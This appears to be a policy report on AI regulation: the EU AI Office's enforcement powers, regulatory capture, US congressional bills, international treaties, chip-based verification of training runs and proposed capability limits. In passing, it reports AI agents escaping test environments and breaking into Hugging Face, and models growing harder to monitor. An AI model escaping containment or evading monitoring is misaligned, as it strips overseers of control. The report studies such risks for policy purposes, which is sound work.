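A regulator's mandate is the law that defines which companies it supervises and what it may order them to do. To use that mandate well, the regulator needs a right to see the companies' information, enough expert staff to understand it, and penalties of different sizes. A regulator that could only ban products would rarely act, because a ban also hurts customers who depend on the product. Companies could then safely ignore its smaller complaints.

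Regulators also need supervision. Courts can overturn decisions that exceed a regulator's powers or lack evidence, and legislators can question its officials, change its budget and rewrite its mandate. Both checks work better when officials have to give reasons that others can examine.

### How much capture there is

Regulatory capture is hard to prove in a single case, because officials who side with a company may have been persuaded by a good argument. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many decisions.

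Thomas Lambert (2019) found that regulators were about 45% less likely to take enforcement action against American banks that lobbied than against those that did not. The lobbying banks also took more risks and performed worse, so better behaviour doesn't seem to explain why they faced less enforcement.

The evidence on officials who move to jobs in industry is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US securities regulator and found that those who expected to move to private firms seemed to pursue their cases harder, perhaps to show their skill. Lawyers based in Washington, however, showed some signs of leniency.

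The nature of the job may explain the difference. A patent examiner can please a future employer by approving applications, while a trial lawyer can impress one by winning cases. An AI regulator might therefore worry less about testers, who show their skill by finding flaws, than about the officials who decide how to act on the results. Strict limits on later employment would also make it harder to hire engineers, whom AI companies pay far more than governments do.

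Dependence on industry knowledge can have a similar effect even when no one is offered a job. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 proposed US rules. Agencies tended to change the final rules as businesses wanted, but not as other commenters wanted. The businesses may have supplied better evidence, as one would expect if they knew more than the other commenters.

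This problem could be worse in AI, where companies keep their strongest models in-house. Leading developers, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are already pressing the EU for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Their knowledge would improve the standards, but they would also help choose the rules that officials use to judge them.

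### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Before August 2026 it depended on companies' goodwill. In the spring, for example, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to give EU bodies access to its Mythos model, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

Since 2 August the EU AI Office has been able to compel companies. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If a company offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter without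 a fine.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets evaluators ask for a model's weights, its source code and any access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company stop logging what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them. But those logs could also show whether an evaluator had misused or copied the model, so the Commission should keep a secure record of its own.

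In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if it has made a preliminary finding that the company broke the law. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings, and access to the evidence if the company asks. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million. If breaking a rule would earn the company €100 million, even the maximum fine deters it only if it thinks the chance of paying is greater than one in six. Basing the fine on the previous year's turnover also favors fast-growing companies. If a company's turnover rises tenfold in a year, the 3% limit amounts to 0.3% of its current turnover.

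The chance of being fined depends partly on how many people enforce the rules. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank that Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

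With so few staff, the office has to trust much of what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

The office also gets advice from a panel of 60 independent scientists. Tech Policy Press reports that panel members cannot have ties to AI providers. The rule is a sensible protection against capture, but it also excludes the people who know the newest models best.

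### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Developers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions.

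Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a Euractiv report, lists some of what the Commission asked: how companies protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they follow the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). This was a good question to ask every developer, but the Commission asked it after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

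The office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. By late November it had asked for more details, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, the office had announced no fine, recall or finding that either company had broken the law.

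That is not unusually slow for the Commission. It opened a case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. But an AI company may have replaced the model under investigation by the time such a case ends, so the emergency power and binding promises will probably matter more than fines for AI.

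### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. Both companies' incidents happened during testing. Bot Mutiny quotes Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

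An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the office would not enforce the Act during testing but could intervene once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), written before the incidents, gives the Commission some support. It argues that the Act can apply once a company puts a model to work in-house, for example to write its code. The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research, but Apollo thinks this exemption doesn't cover research aimed at making products. However, Apollo accepts that testing before any kind of deployment is exempt, which seems to cover an unreleased model in a hacking test.

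Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the agent as a combination of a GPT model and one that OpenAI had not yet released. If the GPT model was already on the EU market at the time of the breach, the exemption for testing before release would no longer cover it, which may also strengthen the case against OpenAI.

Scannell's reading fits the wording of the testing exemption better, but it would leave a serious gap, because a test can harm people long before a company has anything to sell. Even the Commission's reading would let the office act only after an escape, though checking the test network beforehand would be more useful. EU legislators could settle the matter by extending the Act to dangerous testing, much as California's SB 53 covers the risks of using models in-house.

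### The proposals in Congress

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office, and the main federal proposals differ widely in how much power they would give the government.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the mildest of the bills. It would require the largest developers to publish risk frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, according to the sponsors' summary cited in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency, such as a loss of control.

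A group of senators has been drafting a third bill, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of some models.

| Proposal | Power | Main check or limit |
|---|---|---|
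| FRONTIER Act | Require disclosure, audits and incident reports | Covers only developers with large research budgets; the sponsors describe no power to stop a release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a model shut down or limited; fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying | Emergencies only |
| Senate draft | Enforce a duty of care; block unsafe models | Companies could challenge a block in federal court |

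The limit in the Kill Switch Act is weaker than it looks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which models and incidents the law covers, and that agency is part of the department that would order the shutdowns. Ignoring an order for 30 days could cost a company $600 million, so most companies would comply before challenging the order in court.

The Senate draft has a clearer check, but the value of that check would depend on how fast the courts worked. The senators had not agreed on how much power to give the government or who should test the models. Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts.

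Two other Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, have proposed an AI Safety Board. Such a board's independence would depend heavily on who could dismiss its members. In 2025 Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the commission's statute allows a president to remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. The two House bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. In the Senate, John Thune will no longer be majority leader, and Ted Cruz will no longer chair the committee handling the draft. The change of control probably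 makes a final bill more likely to include government testing, but Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Should federal law override state laws?

Federal law prevails over state law in the United States, but Congress can choose whether to set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state laws.

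Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. They also argue that because a model is the same product everywhere, one large state can in effect regulate it for the whole country. Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not, and that an override would stop states from correcting a weak federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive order cannot override them by itself.

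Banking offers some evidence for both sides. In 2004 a federal regulator exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found that national banks in states with such laws then increased their lending of mortgages with early repayment penalties relative to national banks elsewhere. Where national banks had a large share of the market, their state-regulated competitors also began to make more risky loans. But Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting, and found that the federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often.

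Federal control can be stricter or laxer, depending on the rule and who enforces it. The burden of conflicting rules seems small for frontier AI so far, because California and New York have similar laws and exempt most small firms. Congress could reasonably override state rules where a federal law is at least as strict, but it would be a mistake, for example, to cancel Illinois's audit requirement in return for a federal law without audits.

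### Too weak or too powerful

A weak regulator may end up relying on the company it is supposed to oversee, as the FAA did when it let Boeing's employees certify much of the 737 MAX. A regulator with too much power may act without clear standards or reasons, as the White House did when it restricted AI models in June 2026. An agency can have both faults if it can block any model but lacks the staff to test one, because it then has to rely on what companies tell it. The case against Fable, for example, reportedly began with research by Amazon.

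Hiring more experts can therefore make a regulator both less arbitrary and less dependent. Publishing the reasons for its decisions and records of its meetings with companies would help with both problems, since secrecy can hide favours to companies as well as threats against them. Court review mainly prevents abuse, but it can weaken a regulator if companies use it to delay every order. An emergency order should therefore stay in force while the court hears the case.

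Pressure can also come from another government. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a law other than the AI Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. The Commission both enforces the AI Act and negotiates trade with the United States. If it decides not to fine OpenAI or Anthropic, it should publish its legal reasons, because outsiders could not otherwise tell whether the threat had influenced the decision.

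## International coordination

A national regulator can control what companies do and sell in its own country, but an escaped AI agent or an engineered pathogen can hurt people anywhere. Countries that want protection from one another's accidents need agreements, and there is no world government to enforce them.

### Why national rules may not be enough

A company that faces strict rules at home could train its models elsewhere. It would still have to obey the rules of the countries where it sells them, which is how the EU regulates American developers. But rules about sales do little to prevent an accident in a foreign data centre. Governments also fear that restraint will let a rival country take the lead, so each may wait for the other to slow down.

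Model weights cross borders more easily than companies do. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In hacking ability, Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months.

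If the United States kept a dangerous closed model off the market for a year, people could probably download something similar before the year was over. Even a few months would give defenders time to fix security holes. The gap between American and Chinese models might also widen if American companies slowed down, because Chinese developers partly learn from American models through distillation. An unnamed US official told Reuters in November that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

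Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web. The model's predecessor had scored 33%. American officials had no say in how much material Moonshot removed.

### When a state keeps an agreement

Suppose a state would gain *G* by cheating on an agreement, the other parties would detect the cheating with probability *p*, and the penalty would then cost the cheater *F*. A state that considers only these costs and benefits keeps the agreement if

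*p* × *F* > *G*.

If a violation brings a gain of 5 and a penalty of 20, the chance of detection must exceed 25% to deter it. A penalty of 50 would lower that threshold to 10%. If the penalty is only 4, even certain detection is not enough.

The penalty also has to be believable. If a state considering cheating thinks the others have only an even chance of agreeing on sanctions, a penalty of 20 deters it only as much as a certain penalty of 10, and the chance of detection must exceed 50% to prevent cheating. With AI, late detection is also a problem, because a state that has already trained a powerful model has most of what it wanted and may be better able to resist punishment.

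The gain from cheating, *G*, depends partly on what a state expects its rivals to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a trust dilemma. Each country would rather hold back if the other did too, because trying to win could start a war. *G* is then negative as long as the rival complies, so fear of conflict may be enough to keep a state in the agreement without the threat of sanctions. But a government that expects to control a superintelligence and win safely would expect a large gain from cheating. Inspections would help in both cases, since they deter a state that wants to cheat and reassure one that would race only because it feared its rival would.

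International agreements are easier to enforce on some subjects than on others. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that trade agreements rest on an exchange of benefits, so a country that loses sales because another breaks the rules has a reason to bring a claim. Governments have no comparable interest in how another state treats its own citizens, and human rights treaties rely mostly on reports and complaints. In disarmament, every party has an interest in how the others behave, which is why independent inspection matters so much. A limit on dangerous AI training would be closest to disarmament.

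### Whether treaties work

Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest review of the evidence on treaties' effects in 2022. In ten years of work, the team searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. To compare outcomes as different as trade and child labour, the researchers converted the results into z-statistics, which measure how clearly an effect differs from zero.

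Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that studies even associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

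Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only treaty design choice that seemed to help, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency did not. The compliance condition may explain this, because oversight raises *p*, but if *F* is zero the product is still zero. Treaties with fewer negotiating parties also tended to do better, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it.

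Treaty effects looked larger when researchers measured them at signature than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations may change what governments consider normal. But governments may sign when they have already decided to change course, and researchers would then attribute the effects of that decision to the treaty.

These numbers do not support the conclusion that most treaties fail. Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers have studied many treaties too little to show a benefit. A z-statistic also depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data, so a large effect in a small study can look weak. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* describes a more basic disagreement, in which some analysts judge a treaty by whether it solved the problem and others by whether it produced new rules or changed behaviour.

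Security treaties are especially hard to judge because success means that a weapon never appeared. In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for how willing each state already was to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and still found that ratifying it made states less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The average effect of security treaties is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any one of them.

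### Four treaties compared

| Treaty | Verification | Penalties | Substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Countries report production and trade; scientists can measure the chemicals in the air | Trade restrictions | Known on paper, but industry still had to develop them | Countries phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Inspectors account for nuclear material and visit sites | Referral to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions | Civilian nuclear power; protection by a nuclear-armed ally | Nine nuclear-armed states, far fewer than many feared |
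| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Declarations and inspections of stockpiles and industry | Loss of voting rights, trade limits, referral to the Security Council | Other weapons do most of the same military jobs | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No inspectorate | Complaint to the Security Council | Other weapons, including nuclear ones | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |

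In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, rich countries agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Members restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out and threatened to ban goods made with CFCs, so a factory had little to gain by moving to one of those countries. *LAWS666*, a set of law course notes, adds that few factories could make CFCs at the time, which made production easy to monitor.

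Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested some commentators' claim that the treaty succeeded only because substitutes already existed. The study compared 14 possible substitutes with molecules that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the others and scientific articles by 500%. Another statistical method gave smaller rises of about 135% and 180%. Patents climbed gradually, whereas they should have jumped as soon as governments signed if companies had been hiding finished inventions. Chemists had known the substitutes for decades, but companies still had to test them for toxicity and adapt their equipment.

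CFC production and use fell by more than 80% within a decade. Dugoua argues that a modest but binding first step led companies to innovate, which made later steps cheaper. Governments moved to a complete ban through amendments in 1990 and 1992. Something similar could happen with AI if a credible limit on the most dangerous systems encouraged companies to develop safer ones that provide most of the benefits. But chemists had a list of candidate substitutes for CFCs, and there is no guarantee that such AI systems are possible.

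The Montreal Protocol also had weaknesses. Farm exporters claimed so many "critical use" exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide that they threatened to defeat the limits. Emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 began rising again after 2012. Scientists used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after they published their findings. Air measurements could not detect a secret AI training run in the same way.

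Nuclear inspectors rely on the fact that a bomb needs a minimum amount of material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one, and checks that no such amount has gone missing from declared sites. These checks missed Iraq's secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, so many states later accepted wider inspections. In North Korea, inspectors detected false plutonium accounts in 1992, but the penalties were too weak to stop the country from announcing its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006.

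President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was not the only reason that fewer did. American and Soviet allies also had less need for their own weapons because they could rely on the superpowers'.

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both ban a whole class of weapon and deal with materials that have peaceful uses. But only the chemical convention has inspectors, who watched its members destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The inspectors can count only the weapons a state declares. The convention also lets any member demand a sudden inspection of another, but no member did so in its first 25 years.

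The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but violated it with a weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. Talks on inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected a draft, partly because it doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* finds that the convention and a UN Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis for requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders, but that consensus on new duties would be difficult to reach. The convention also does not prohibit peaceful research, so a scientist could create a mirror bacterium without violating it.

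### What countries have agreed about AI

| Agreement | Who joined | What binds them |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Nothing; it states shared concerns about frontier AI |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu | Voluntary promises, including to publish safety frameworks |
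| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Early signatories included the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan | International law for those that ratify it, but no set penalties |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | 40 experts sit on the panel; all UN members can join the Dialogue | Nothing; the panel reports and the Dialogue discusses |
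| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Nothing |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI, and lets each country decide how to deal with private companies. It exempts national security and excludes defence. A country could therefore comply fully without limiting the training of frontier models.

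The UN panel could help governments agree on the facts, which is useful before they negotiate anything stricter. But not all governments support it. The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointment of its members, which the General Assembly approved in February 2026.

The Paris Call contains the most specific promises about frontier AI, but The Next Web reported that it sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a non-binding appeal for countries to develop a global framework backed by independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

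Other efforts are at an early stage. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the EU has renewed its push for a global pact through the G7, G20 and UN, as Uuk reports. European officials hope the Democrats' victory in Congress will make an agreement more likely.

An agreement could start with only some countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that some proposals favour a treaty between two states as more feasible in the near term, while others would rely on existing institutions. The United States and China are the obvious pair because they have the leading developers. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique,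 according to Reuters. The two governments have announced no agreement to limit frontier training.

### How to check a large training run

Most detailed proposals for international AI agreements rely on controlling the specialised chips that frontier AI needs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals and divides the inspectors' work into three tasks: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the agreement, making sure that new chips go to monitored data centres, and finding hidden chips.

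New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms supply the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. An agency could record each chip at the factory and follow it to its data centre. If a factory refused to take part, governments could cut off its supply of equipment.

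Inspectors at a monitored data centre would have to distinguish permitted work from a banned training run. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and devices on the chips. It also suggests slowing the connections between chips, because a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, while many chips can answer users' questions without fast connections.

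A developer could also keep records of its computation by saving copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data used in each interval. Inspectors would then pick a few intervals at random, rerun the calculation and check whether they got the next saved copy. This can expose a false account of a declared run with a small fraction of the computation needed to repeat all of it, but it can't reveal a run that nobody declared.

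*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another option, monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world in a way that would not require two rival countries to trust the same processor. All these checks have to deal with deliberate attempts to disguise forbidden work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users or models might make it look permitted, much as a jailbreak gets past a safety filter.

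*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary inspections "currently deployable", but notes that they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring. The IAEA already combines inspections with remote surveillance and satellite images. Chip tracking mostly needs political agreement, while many of the devices that would check the work done on chips still need development.

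### What cheaper training would undermine

Finding hidden chips is the weakest part of the system. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but located the data centres for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked for large sites in public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones may look like ordinary buildings.

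A site just below that limit could still provide enough computing power to train a frontier model. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations, SB 53's threshold for such a model, in under ten months. A secret project would also need a leading developer's methods and data, but its size alone would not necessarily reveal it.

Better training methods will make training runs even easier to hide. If the computation required falls by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 30,000 chips today will take about 1,100 in three years. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that monitoring declared chips also cannot stop researchers from finding more efficient methods in a secret data centre.

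Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking and the monitoring of known sites to hold up better, though at greater cost, because inspectors can follow each chip even if a violation requires only a few. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search only for those sold before the agreement began. Governments therefore have a reason to start tracking chips before they agree on what to limit. The analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, which might also become powerful enough to matter.

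*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers these methods unlikely to hold up against superintelligent AI, so an agreement would have to achieve its purpose before anyone built such a system.

### Chip export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands added limits on exports of chip-making equipment. Coordination among a few suppliers avoids the difficulty of getting many countries to agree, but China never consented to the restrictions and has a strong incentive to evade them.

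Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting them in overseas data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this overseas access entirely, unnamed sources told The Business Times. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed chips were also being smuggled.

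*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes several ways to check where chips have gone. Officials could inspect a data centre by video, or ask a buyer at short notice to return particular chips. If a buyer has secretly resold a fifth of its chips and officials ask for ten at random, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be missing.

Timing how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server could also help verify its location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer.

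The same techniques could later help verify a treaty, which may be the best safety argument for developing them now. The export controls themselves mainly slow one group of developers and leave those in the United States free to go faster. They could allow more time for safety work if the leaders use it that way. They could also convince China that the real aim is to keep it behind, which would make it harder to agree on limits for both sides. Washington has since applied export controls to American models as well, in the case of Fable.

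### Limits agreed among companies

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

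OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and better models score lower. "Pretraining loss" is the logarithm of perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki accepted that publishing them would help competitors but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

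Perplexity has a real advantage over a compute threshold, because it falls when a company finds a more efficient method as well as when it uses more chips. But it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December that a limit based on it would miss what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the figures:

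| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Overall ability, as scored by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) makes a similar comparison between GPT-4o and o3. Kaplan also worries that companies could easily make the loss worse without weakening the model, or put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. More reinforcement learning could be dangerous, because Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

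Kaplan was open to the idea. He published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work on common measures, and suggested also tracking a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of how to game a limit on pre-training perplexity in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could read the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit held. A company that then broke the agreement could use all its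 saved-up discoveries at once and recover much of the progress the limit had delayed. They would still support the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the principles of Anthropic's Dario Amodei embedded evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such evaluators could greatly raise the chance of detecting violations, but a company that broke a voluntary promise would still lose little except its reputation. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also face antitrust problems, so they would probably need a government's permission.

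Moonshot could undermine even a well-enforced agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic. Its open-weight model is only about three months behind theirs, so the company could soon pass a limit it had never accepted. Both American companies would then have a reason to abandon the agreement.

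## Expert rankings, public preferences and costs

No experiment has compared licensing, audits and disclosure for frontier AI. The nearest substitute is to ask experts which measures they expect to work and the public which ones it would support.

### What experts expect to work

In December 2024 Risto Uuk and colleagues published a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures against systemic risks from general-purpose AI. They drew the measures from earlier research and chose experts who had written influential publications, led professional organisations or taken part in major AI conferences. Their expertise covered AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. Three measures ranked highest. The ranges below show how agreement varied by type of risk.

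| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |

The ranges overlap so much that the order within the top three means little. Even a random sample of 76 people would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points around a result of 80%, and this sample was not random. Uuk also works for a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules. At least 91% of the experts thought each of the 27 measures technically feasible, so the feasibility ratings hardly distinguish one measure from another. They also don't cover what a measure would cost or whether a legislature would pass it.

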